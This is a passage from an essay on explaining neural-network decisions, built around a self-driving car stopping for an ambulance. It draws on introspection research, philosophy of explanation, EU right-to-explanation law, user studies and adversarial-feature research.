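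In 2002 Wallis, Chatziastros and Bülthoff reported that drivers in a simulator could not complete a lane change without visual feedback, even when the simulator moved with the steering. People asked to make the steering movements for a lane change and for a corner made very similar movements, although only the lane change needs a second turn. Brief glimpses of the road restored normal steering. Xu and Wallis (2018), in *When flow is not enough*, found that drivers still made the error when they could see optic flow, the motion of the visual scene as the car moves through it.

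The failure does not seem to carry over to real cars. In a test with an instrumented vehicle, drivers changed lanes accurately without visual feedback, probably because they could feel the car's motion. The experiments still suggest that someone who changes lanes every day can be mistaken about what her hands are doing, though they do not show that people need to see the road for every part of a lane change. If an examiner asked Sarah how she changed lanes, she might sincerely answer "I turned left and then straightened up" and still describe her steering poorly. If asked why she changed lanes, she could still truthfully answer "To get past a parked bus."

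### Reasons invented afterwards

Sarah might also be wrong about why she acted. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people often cannot say what influenced their choices and judgements. In its best-known study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

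They also discuss an experiment by Maier, who asked people to join two cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third later reported that this hint had helped, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which does not help solve the problem. They all credited the twirling and denied that the real hint had mattered.

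Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people work out what probably influenced them from general beliefs about what causes what. In another of their studies, students read an upsetting scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional effect, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the effect. Students who read the version without it predicted much the same. Those who read the description therefore seemed to know no more about its influence on them than those who hadn't.

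In choice-blindness experiments, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many people did not notice the switch and explained why they had chosen that face. An invented reason can evidently sound like a real one, which is also a problem for driving models that describe their own actions. But these people were explaining a choice they had not made, so it does not follow that people are usually wrong about their reasons for choices they did make.

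Critics also object that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of Nisbett and Bellows's study found clear evidence that people did have access to their own processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study are wrong about what introspection should be expected to reveal.

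The distinction between motivating and explanatory reasons supports a similar objection. A shopper who says she chose the right-hand pair of stockings for its finer knit may be reporting exactly what she had in mind. The knit was not finer, but the pair's position may explain why she thought it was, perhaps because shoppers tend to wait to choose until they have seen everything. In that case, position is an explanatory reason, and the supposed finer knit is still her motivating reason. The study cannot show whether she had the knit in mind when she chose or thought of it only when the interviewer asked.

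Nisbett and Wilson expect people's reports to be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause of the response. An ambulance crossing a junction is both, so their theory predicts that Sarah will usually be right when she says she stopped for one. It also predicts that she would give the same answer if she had really braked because the examiner flinched, and her confidence would not help the examiner tell the two cases apart.

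### Is the network being held to a stricter standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence of this kind to argue that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. Judges and loan officers give reasons for their decisions, but they do not reveal the mental processes behind those decisions and are often wrong about those processes. Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) reports, think the double standard may arise because people overestimate how well they understand human decisions.

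Zerilli and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An explanation from the "intentional stance" refers to beliefs and desires, as when we say that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she wants to buy a home and believes she spent too much the week before. An explanation from the "design stance" describes how the parts of a system work together. People accept intentional-stance explanations from one another, so Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithms should normally take a similar form. For example, an insurer might tell a customer how heavily its algorithm weighted her age and night driving, or what she would have to change to get a cheaper policy. By this standard, the friend in the driving-exam story gave the examiner the wrong kind of explanation, since Sarah did not have to describe her neurons.

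Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard of transparency for machines than for people. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the stability system an inaccurate reading of the aircraft's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. An engineer most needs to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, and saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it would leave that out. Algorithms are also usually far easier for engineers to inspect and change than brains are. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for what algorithms do and should by default demand more transparency from them, although the burden of providing it can outweigh this default.

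They also argue that some networks have no intentional explanation to offer. They imagine one that recognises dogs by combining pixel values in a formula that corresponds to no everyday idea. Nobody could say what this network "believes" about dogs, they argue, so its behaviour could be explained only in terms of its design. This argument is weaker, because Dennett's test justifies attributing beliefs to a system if doing so helps people predict its behaviour, and people might predict a network's behaviour well without understanding its internal formulas. Tau is also a formula of this sort. Hardly any driver would recognise it as a description of her own braking, but people can still predict that she will stop for an ambulance.

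In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that opaque algorithms are at least as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency. He has a point, since two equally opaque drivers might both be too opaque. Zerilli and colleagues also allow a stricter standard for machines that could be much more accurate and less biased than people. Their charge of a double standard is then reduced to the narrower point that people and machines should be asked for the same kind of explanation. If the examiner wants the network's activations, he should also ask Sarah for the processes behind her braking, which she couldn't provide.

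### Deciding to stop and controlling the brake

Why Sarah stopped instead of driving on and why she braked as hard as she did are different questions. "Because an ambulance was crossing" can be a true and complete enough answer to the first, but it explains little about the second, since she would have braked in much the same way for a lorry at the same distance and speed. A better answer to the second may involve tau, or some other quantity that researchers have yet to identify, and everyday language has no word for it. The same applies to Dreyfus's expert driver.

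The truth of Sarah's answer also does not depend on her ability to introspect. If she stops when an ambulance crosses and drives on when nothing does, under otherwise similar conditions, that is evidence for her account even if she cannot describe how she reached the decision. Someone who suspected that she had responded to the examiner's flinch instead could repeat the test with an examiner who kept still. Engineers can vary a network's input in the same way.

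But Sarah can also say "I'm going to stop for that ambulance" before she touches the pedal, which suggests that her decision to stop is at least partly separate from her control of the brake. A network trained only to turn images into braking commands need not separate the two. It might compute whether to brake and how hard in a single calculation, in which case an engineer looking for a separate decision to stop would find only the amount of braking.

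## Why might an explanation have to use the user's concepts?

An engineer who could trace every step from the camera image to the brake would know everything that made the car stop, but the examiner in the driving-exam story could hear her full account and still feel that nobody had told him why it stopped. Philosophers, judges and engineers have given several arguments in his favor. These arguments support different demands on an explanation, and some of those demands can be met without using his own vocabulary.

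### Why stop rather than go?

Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained, in this case that the car stopped. The contrast class contains the alternatives the asker has in mind. The relevance relation determines what kind of fact counts as an answer.

"Why did the car stop?" can therefore be several questions. If the alternative is driving on, the answer may be that an ambulance was crossing. If the alternative is swerving into the next lane, the answer may be that a cyclist was there. If the alternative is stopping two metres further on, the answer will be about the control of the brake. The answer also depends on the relevance relation. In van Fraassen's example, blood circulates because the heart pumps it, and also to carry oxygen to the tissues.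 Both answers are true, but someone who wants one will not be satisfied by the other. The examiner wanted to know what on the road the network had responded to, but his friend told him what had happened inside the network.

Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research in psychology and the social sciences found that in everyday explanations, people ask why one thing happened and not another, expect one or two causes picked from many, and adjust their answers to what the listener already knows. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, drew on an earlier version of the survey to criticise the tools engineers use to explain algorithms. Many of these tools give each input feature a single weight for its importance.

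An example from Miller shows why a single weight for each feature can fail as an explanation. Someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she learns it has three wings, she will assume it has lost one and still call it a bee. If it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "wings" can capture this, because their importance depends on how many are missing and what else the creature might be. A map of the pixels that mattered most when the car stopped could have a similar fault, because it might not separate what made the car stop instead of driving on from what made it stop instead of swerving.

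None of this yet shows that the answer must be in the examiner's concepts. Block 42 was above 173 when the car stopped. If it would have been lower had the car driven on, the friend's report does identify a difference between stopping and going. The report fails because of what the examiner doesn't know. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) defines explainability as reasoning applied to insights into a system, which a particular audience comes to understand by interpreting them with its background knowledge.

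But people can learn new concepts. Sokol and Flach compare someone who knows that flipping a switch lights a bulb with someone who knows that the switch closes a circuit and that the current heats the filament. The second person has more to learn but can apply her knowledge to other circuits. Similarly, an hour's lesson on block 42 might help the examiner judge the car better than a phrase he already understood would. So the argument only supports requiring explanations to use concepts their audience has or can learn in the time available, which may be months for an accident investigator but seconds for a passenger.

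The audience's interests also can't fully determine what counts as an explanation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limits on the relevance relation. If an astrologer's interests determine that relation, the positions of the planets can explain why President Kennedy died on the day he did. By that standard, an examiner who believed that cars sense their passengers' moods could get an explanation of the stop in those terms. To rule this out, an explanation has to cite something the stop really depended on, and the listener can only choose among those things.

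### How specific should a cause be?

Some of the things an event depends on may explain it better than others, no matter who is asking. Hilary Putnam's example, from 1975, is a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. A cubical peg slightly less than an inch high goes through the square hole but not the round one. Someone could in principle work this out from the positions of the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought a better explanation was that both objects are rigid and the peg is too big for the round hole. That explanation also applies to brass or oak pegs, whereas the particle calculation applies to only one peg.

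Stephen Yablo made a related idea precise in "Mental Causation" (1992). He imagined Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, who pecks at a triangle that happens to be scarlet. Yablo asked which description of the triangle's colour fits the effect, and he tested each one with counterfactuals:

- If the triangle had been red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked. "Scarlet" is therefore more specific than the effect required.
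- If the triangle had been coloured but not red, she would not have pecked. "Coloured" is therefore not specific enough.

"Red" passes both tests, and Yablo called such a cause proportional to its effect.

The same tests apply to the car. The camera recorded one exact pattern of pixel values. Another ambulance, of a different make and at a slightly different angle, would have produced a different pattern. If the car would have stopped for that ambulance too, the exact pattern is more specific than the stop required, and "an ambulance was crossing" is the better cause. This would be true even for an engineer who could read pixel values as easily as words.

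Sarah would presumably also have braked for a bus that cut across in front of her. If so, under a strict application of the tests, "ambulance" is too specific, and the proportional cause of her stop is that a vehicle was crossing. "Ambulance" would be the right description if she had waited at the green light for an ambulance that was still some way off, but would have driven on ahead of a bus at the same distance. An examiner who wants to know whether a candidate recognises ambulances needs a test of that kind, because he can learn little about it from the junction in the story.

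Proportionality also gives no reason to reject the friend's report, because it compares more and less specific descriptions of the same thing. If any value above 173 would have stopped the car, "above 173" describes what the block did better than an exact reading of, say, 181.4. But the high activation and the ambulance crossing the junction are separate events. The activation comes later in the chain that runs from the ambulance to the brake, and both events can be proportional causes of the stop.

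Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober attacked the principle in "Against Proportionality" (2012), arguing that causal claims themselves involve contrasts. On this view, the triangle's being scarlet rather than green caused Sophie to peck, but its being scarlet rather than crimson did not. Citing the scarlet as the cause is therefore not false, as long as the contrast with green is clear. They also rejected the more modest defence that such a claim, though true, breaks a rule of helpful conversation. An engineer comparing two recorded images, one with an ambulance and one without, may want this sort of contrast between two pixel patterns. The objection defeats the claim that the pixel pattern did not cause the stop, but "ambulance" keeps its practical advantage, because she can also use that explanation to predict how the system will respond to images she has not seen.

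Laura Franklin-Hall raises a more serious objection in "High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'" (2016). On James Woodward's account, people explain an outcome by showing how it would change if they intervened on some variable. Franklin-Hall argues that this account does not sufficiently restrict the choice of variables. If the only colours under consideration are scarlet and blue, "scarlet" is exactly as specific as it needs to be. If any category is allowed, however broad, the best explanation of the car's stop may be that it met "something of the sort that makes this car stop". That category covers ambulances, red lights, walls and faults in the braking computer, so the explanation fits the effect perfectly but gives almost no information.

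A defender of proportionality therefore has to say which categories are eligible. She could restrict them to kinds found in nature, but "ambulance" is not one. If she instead allows only categories people already use, the argument depends on who is asking, and its main attraction was that it did not.

Even with a suitable list of categories, proportionality favours whichever category the network's behaviour follows. If the car stops for flashing lights and not for ambulances as such, the flashing lights are the proportional cause. But if it stops for some mixture of texture and contrast that no language has a word for, proportionality counts against explaining the stops in the examiner's vocabulary. Only experiments can settle what the car is responding to, just as a trainer would need to show Sophie crimson and blue cards to find out what she had learned.

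### Reasons that someone can weigh

People also ask for reasons in order to decide whether an action was justified and who should answer for it. Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith connected this with explainable AI in "From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence" (2022). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a decision rests on the output of an AI system, there may be nobody who can properly be held responsible for it.
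2. Closing this gap often takes a person who makes the particular decision with the system's help.
3. That person is responsible only if she knows enough about what she is deciding.
4. To know enough, particularly when she and the system disagree, she needs an explanation of its recommendation.
5. An explanation that gives reasons is especially suitable, because she can weigh those reasons against her own.

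The remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was in a position a little like this. Suppose the car had instead recommended driving on, while the assistant thought the bus's stop arms were out. If the car reported that some block of the network was at 90, the assistant would have nothing to weigh. If it reported that the stop arms were folded, the assistant could check that against the camera picture, and, if true, it would count in favour of driving on.

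This is a better argument for the user's concepts than the argument from contrast. An activation doesn't count for or against driving on until someone says what it indicates, and people who hold one another to account need to agree on what counts for or against a decision. The argument is also narrower, because it concerns decisions that a person makes with a system's advice, and no person approves the car's decision to brake for an ambulance in front of it. The people who designed, tested and released the car would be responsible for that stop. They could defend it by citing the car's record at thousands of junctions, without giving the network's reason for stopping this time.

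An explanation that draws the assistant's attention to the stop arms is useful for checking whether they are out, even if the network based its recommendation on something else. But the assistant also has to decide how far to trust the recommendation, and an unfaithful explanation can mislead them about that. It would make the system seem to have noticed the stop arms when it had not, and the assistant might then defer to it at the next bus, where the picture is less clear.

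### What the law requires

European law already gives some people a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who was refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile phone operator on the basis of an automated credit assessment. When she asked how the assessment worked, the company that made it gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain data about her equally. This information suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

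An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores that would let her check the result. The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. It suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

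The friend's report about block 42 would fail this standard, and so would a pleasant story that did not match what the system did. The Court tied the right to its purpose of letting people contest decisions about them, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons. It added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. A company would therefore have trouble complying if its system allowed no account that was both faithful and intelligible.

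The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing of someone's personal data, with legal or similarly significant effects on that person, so it has little to do with braking. An insurer that automatically refused to cover a driver because of her recorded braking might have to explain itself under this rule. But a car that stops for an ambulance is not ordinarily making a decision about anyone based on that person's data. A pedestrian whom a car filmed and then hit might argue that the car had made such a decision, but the Court did not consider such a case.

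The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which the AI Act Service Desk sets out in *Article 86*. When an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It excludes point 2 of the annex, which in the Act as adopted in 2024 covered critical infrastructure, including safety components used in managing road traffic.

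Cars come under different rules. An approval authority must check each type of vehicle against safety and environmental standards before it goes on sale, as Squire Patton Boggs explain in *AI Act and the Auto Sector*. The AI Act largely leaves high-risk AI in such products to those rules. An amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the few articles of the Act that still apply directly to this kind of AI, and Article 86 is not one of them.

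The Act can affect cars indirectly. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components. Those requirements include human oversight and transparency towards the organisations that use a system. Future rules might therefore oblige manufacturers to make their cars easier to interpret, but that obligation would not give passengers the right to ask why their taxi stopped.

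### Do explanations help people supervise a car?

The remaining case for using the user's concepts is practical. People who understand what a car is responding to should be better at predicting it and at noticing when to step in. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Why did my car just do that?* with 64 university students, who drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The simulated car could brake by itself when a collision was imminent. Before it braked, one of four equal groups heard "Car is braking", which the researchers called a "how" message. Another heard "Obstacle ahead", a "why" message. A third heard both in one sentence, and the last heard nothing.

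Students who heard only the "how" message ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" led drivers to leave too much to the car. But adding the reason made no difference for students who heard no "how" message. Running over the edge was also the only one of six safety measures to show an effect; the others included collisions, missed stop signs and speeding. With 16 people in each group and six measures, one positive result is weak evidence that reasons make drivers safer.

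The experiment also did not test whether explanations need the user's concepts. The messages, such as "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead", all used ordinary words and differed in what they were about. Even the helpful reason was very general, since drivers heard "obstacle" whether the hazard was debris or a pedestrian. That may be all the detail worth giving someone who has about a second to react. A Stanford dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, adds two experiments in a real car on public roads, with messages on a screen. Drivers strongly preferred to be kept informed, but too much information overwhelmed them.

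More recent research has looked at the form of explanation people prefer. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 people short animations of traffic seen from above, drawn from 14 scenarios. In one, a blue car turns right at a corner where a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians. The researchers asked each person to describe what the car did, explain why it did that rather than something else to reach its goal, explain what influenced it, and say what changes would have made it act differently. They told half of the participants that the car was self-driving.

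Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations. They slightly preferred explanations written in response to the questions about goals and influences over those about what would have made the car act differently. The best predictor of a high rating, both for quality and for helping people judge when to trust the car, was how far they thought an explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. An explanation that the car turned right to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" scored 2.

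When the researchers asked only for a description, 38 per cent of the answers still used the language of purpose, in phrases such as "waited for" or "in order to". Raters also gave explanations similar ratings whether or not the writers had been told that the car was self-driving. This result is less striking because the questions the raters answered always referred to a self-driving car.

These ratings are evidence about what people like to hear. The writers had only watched an animation with no controller behind it, so their explanations could not be faithful to how a controller worked. A manufacturer could presumably get high ratings the same way, by giving plausible purposes for whatever its cars did.

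Explaining a car's behavior by its purpose can mislead supervisors. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people value purposes because goals hold steady when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another road if her usual one is closed. So a passenger who hears that the car stopped to let an ambulance through will expect it to reverse if it is later blocking an ambulance. If the network only brakes for things that cross in front of the car, she will be wrong, and the more satisfying explanation will have left her worse prepared than "it brakes when something crosses". Purposes will predict the car's behavior well only if it has something like the flexibility that Hurley required of an animal with reasons.

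The explanations people like best can also differ from those that best help them predict a system. In research that Gyevnar and colleagues review, counterfactual explanations of simple algorithms helped people predict them better. One algorithm judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and a typical explanation was that she would have been under the limit after three drinks. In the driving animations, people liked counterfactuals least, but nobody tested how well they could predict the cars afterwards. The user studies of CW-Net, a system that explains a car's planner in human concepts, come closer to testing this.

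According to *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), a driver who has to take over from an automated system usually has only a few seconds. In one of its examples, a Tesla on Autopilot mistakes the markings of an exit lane for those of its own lane and steers off the road. A display reading "following lane" beside a picture of the exit would show the driver what was wrong in time to correct it. The words help her because they use concepts she already has, but only if they describe what is steering the car.

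A short account in familiar words will also be wrong somewhere. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified accounts of algorithms to Newtonian physics, which works for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Users need to know where such an account stops being reliable. "It stops for ambulances" might describe a network well in daylight and badly at night, and a safety driver who had heard only that account would not know to be more ready to brake for ambulances after dark.

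### Testing instead of explaining

Maya Krishnan's "Against Interpretability" (2020) questions whether people need such accounts. She argues that nobody has defined "interpretable" precisely enough as applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. Since there may be other ways to get those things, it is a mistake to treat the lack of an interpretation as the problem itself.

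The examiner's further aim is to keep dangerous drivers off the road. He could pursue it by sending ambulances across the car's path many times, in different weather and traffic, and counting the car's failures. If the car passed, he could license it without knowing anything about block 42. Human driving tests already work largely this way, since examiners spend most of the time watching what candidates do.

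It takes many trials to show that failures are rare. If the car fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. After 300 faultless trials, the examiner can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the car fails less than about once in 100 encounters. To be as confident that it fails less than once in 10,000, he would need about 30,000 faultless trials, and the result would hold only for encounters like the ones he had tested.

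An explanation can shorten this work by showing engineers what to test. If they found that the car's stops depended on the brake lights of other cars, they could send an ambulance across an otherwise empty road and learn more from a few trials than from thousands in traffic. But this explanation is for engineers, and it could use whatever terms they find useful.

Testing also requires human concepts, because someone has to decide that the trials should include ambulances with their sirens off, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The user's concepts are therefore part of the test design, but nothing in the network has to correspond to them. This is enough for many of the purposes behind the claim about usefulness, including deciding whether to grant a licence.

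A record of good performance is less helpful to someone asking about a single event. The woman in Vienna wanted to know why the operator had refused her, and the company could not have satisfied her by showing that its scores were usually accurate. For a car, engineers can sometimes answer such a question by experiment. If they have the recording, they can edit out the ambulance and run the network again. If the car now drives on, they can tell the examiner that it would not have stopped without the ambulance. That answers his question in his own words, and the engineers can do it without interpreting the network's activations. They would have to leave the other cars' brake lights unchanged, because a network that had learned to follow those lights would also drive on if the edit removed them.

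## Can a machine's concepts always be put into the user's?

Engineers can edit the ambulance out of a recording to tell the examiner why the car stopped on one occasion. To predict what the car will do at other junctions, he needs a translation between the network's variables and his own concepts that works across scenes. Such a translation may not exist, because the network may rely on patterns he has no words for.

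### Two routes to one prediction

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for a translation, called inference equivariance. In its example, Donald Duck is cold and has lost the manual for his thermostat, which has a wheel and a numerical display, neither labelled in terms of heat. When he turns the wheel to 6, the display drops to 1 and he is too hot. At 4, the display shows 2 and he is comfortable. He learns to read wheel positions as amounts of heat. He can then predict his comfort either from the display or from how warm he expects the room to be, and the thermostat is interpretable to him if the two predictions agree.

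The general version can be drawn as a square. At the top left is the machine's input, such as a camera image. An arrow along the top represents the model and leads to its output, such as a braking command. The arrows down the sides represent the translation, one from the image to the user's description of the scene and the other from the command to her description of the action. An arrow along the bottom, from the first description to the second, represents her own reasoning. The model is interpretable to her if both routes from the top left to the bottom right give the same result for every input x, so that τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)), where m is the model, h is her reasoning and τ is the translation. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* adds that a model is partly interpretable if this holds for only some inputs.

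Suppose the examiner thinks the car will drive on only if the light is green and no ambulance is present. But the network has a detector for flashing lights and none for ambulances, so it drives on whenever the light is green and nothing is flashing. For simplicity, assume that only ambulances flash.

| Ambulance present? | Light green? | Examiner predicts | Network's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | drives on | drives on |
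| No | No | stops | stops |
| Yes | Yes | stops | stops if the ambulance's lights are flashing, otherwise drives on |
| Yes | No | stops | stops |

The match fails in the third row, where an ambulance crosses with its lights off. The examiner sees an ambulance and predicts a stop, but the car drives on. The detector also misses an unlit ambulance in the fourth row, but a red traffic light stops the car anyway. A test that sent ambulances across only when the car had a red traffic light would never reveal the fault.

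The examiner could restore the match by asking whether anything in the scene is flashing, and his predictions would then be right in every case. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* holds that any function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some way of reasoning will fit it. But the examiner wanted to know about ambulances, and the car he can now predict doesn't always stop for them.

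He could also restore the match with a bad translation. Suppose he labels the detector "ambulance" and starts from its readings instead of the picture. He then counts an unlit ambulance as "no ambulance" and correctly predicts that the car will drive on. The two routes now agree everywhere, but only because the label is wrong in exactly the cases where the network fails. To rule this out, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* also requires a translation to be sound, meaning that whatever satisfies the machine's term must satisfy the user's. This translation is unsound because the unlit ambulance satisfies "nothing flashing" but not "no ambulance".

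Labels can also be swapped without affecting the predictions. A better network might have one variable for ambulances and another for red lights, either of which makes it stop. If an engineer mixed up the two labels, the examiner could still predict every stop from the variables, but he would often give the wrong reason. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the variables with real scenes, for instance with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a named concept from a network's activations. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* calls the ability to predict a model's outputs "essential (but not enough)".

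### Which user, and how many cases?

The test depends on the user because the bottom of the square contains her reasoning. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* describes a model whose output is high when exactly one of its two inputs is on, like a stair light with a switch on each floor. A student who can think only of factors that each add or subtract a fixed amount will get this model wrong. Since each input alone raises the output, she has to expect both together to raise it further. A researcher who can also consider combinations of inputs gets all four cases right. The student already knows what both inputs mean, so translating them into familiar words wouldn't help her. An explanation in the user's concepts can fail in the same way if she can't follow how the system combines them.

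The number of factors matters too. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a thermostat with 100 knobs, far more than the seven or so things that people can keep in mind at once. They suggest that a thermostat with 365 knobs would be easier to use if only one knob worked each day and a light showed which one. A car could show its passenger the one or two facts that matter at the current junction, but its choice of facts would also have to reflect how it actually made its decision.

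Nobody can check the match for every input. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 2ⁿ cases, so there are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* incorrectly says that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is commonly estimated at around 10⁸⁰. Even so, a computer that checked a billion images a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

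The proposed solution is to find a small set of intermediate variables that keep everything in the image relevant to the output, so that someone who knew their values could ignore the pixels. Ten yes-or-no variables have only 1,024 combinations, and checking one combination covers every image that produces it. Engineers can build such variables into a network by adding a concept layer. They train its units to represent named human concepts and make the decision depend only on that layer. A network without a concept layer may have no such small set of variables, or may have one whose variables nobody has words for.

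Engineers sometimes try to avoid this problem by explaining a network with a second, simpler model. That requires two translations, one from the network to the simpler model and one from that model to the user. If each is right in 95 per cent of cases, the user may be wrong about the network in as many as 10 per cent.

### Patterns that people do not see

The best-known evidence for variables that people have no word for comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks make these mistakes because they have learned real regularities that people don't perceive.

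In their terms, a feature is any function f that assigns a number to an image x. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps classify ordinary images, but a tiny change can make it point to the wrong class.

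To find out whether such features were enough to learn from, the researchers made a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they altered an image of a dog imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on thousands of these images and tested it on ordinary ones with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so learning from what people could see in the images would consistently lead to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7 per cent, far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

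If the same is true of ambulances, a network could learn to recognise them from pictures that everyone would take for mislabelled buses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, people cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to them and faithful to the model. This is too strong as a general rule, because the experiment shows that these features are enough for fair accuracy, but not how much an ordinary network relies on them. If a network recognised ambulances mostly by shape, an explanation in terms of shape would be mostly faithful.

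It is also unclear how foreign these features are. They count as non-robust because small changes disrupt them, which doesn't mean that people could never understand them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are entangled with patterns that people recognise, and others are quirks of a particular dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular network. So an engineer who found that a small change to an image stopped the car from braking for an ambulance would not yet know whether she had found a concept that people lack or just a fault.

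### Is the pattern in the world or in the camera?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) accepts that many of these features are predictive but denies that they must therefore be real features of the things in the picture. They could be artefacts, produced by the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the light was coming from, but its streaks depend as much on the lens as on the light source. Buckner also describes a forest on his cycling route in Germany where flickering sunlight would trigger a visual migraine. The jagged pattern he saw was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest.

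A driving network could learn a similar feature from the flare that an ambulance's blue lamps produce in one kind of camera. The feature would work well until the manufacturer changed the lens. It would also translate easily as "blue lens flare", because photographers already have a name for the effect. So a feature can look meaningless until someone works out what causes it, and may then be easy to describe.

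Buckner also warns against dismissing a feature just because people can't perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. These contrasts matter in mating displays, so an observer who ignored them would misunderstand the displays. A car with an infrared camera might likewise respond to real features that its passengers can't see.

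Buckner suggests two ways to tell real features from artefacts. One is to train several quite different networks on the same data, because a feature they all find is less likely to be a product of any one network. The other is to intervene, because he thinks a feature has a better claim to be real if scientists can use it to change the thing they are studying. Treating his migraine, for example, would have changed nothing about the forest. He doubts that every science should require this test. Whether something is an artefact also depends on the purpose, since lens flares can be deliberate, as the hundreds in J. J. Abrams's *Star Trek* film were.

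Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, looked for patterns of this kind inside DINOv2, a vision model that learned from a huge collection of images without labels. The model describes each small patch of an image with 768 numbers. The researchers trained a second network to rebuild these numbers by adding together at most eight entries from a dictionary of 32,000, which it learned at the same time. Each entry is meant to stand for one pattern that the model detects.

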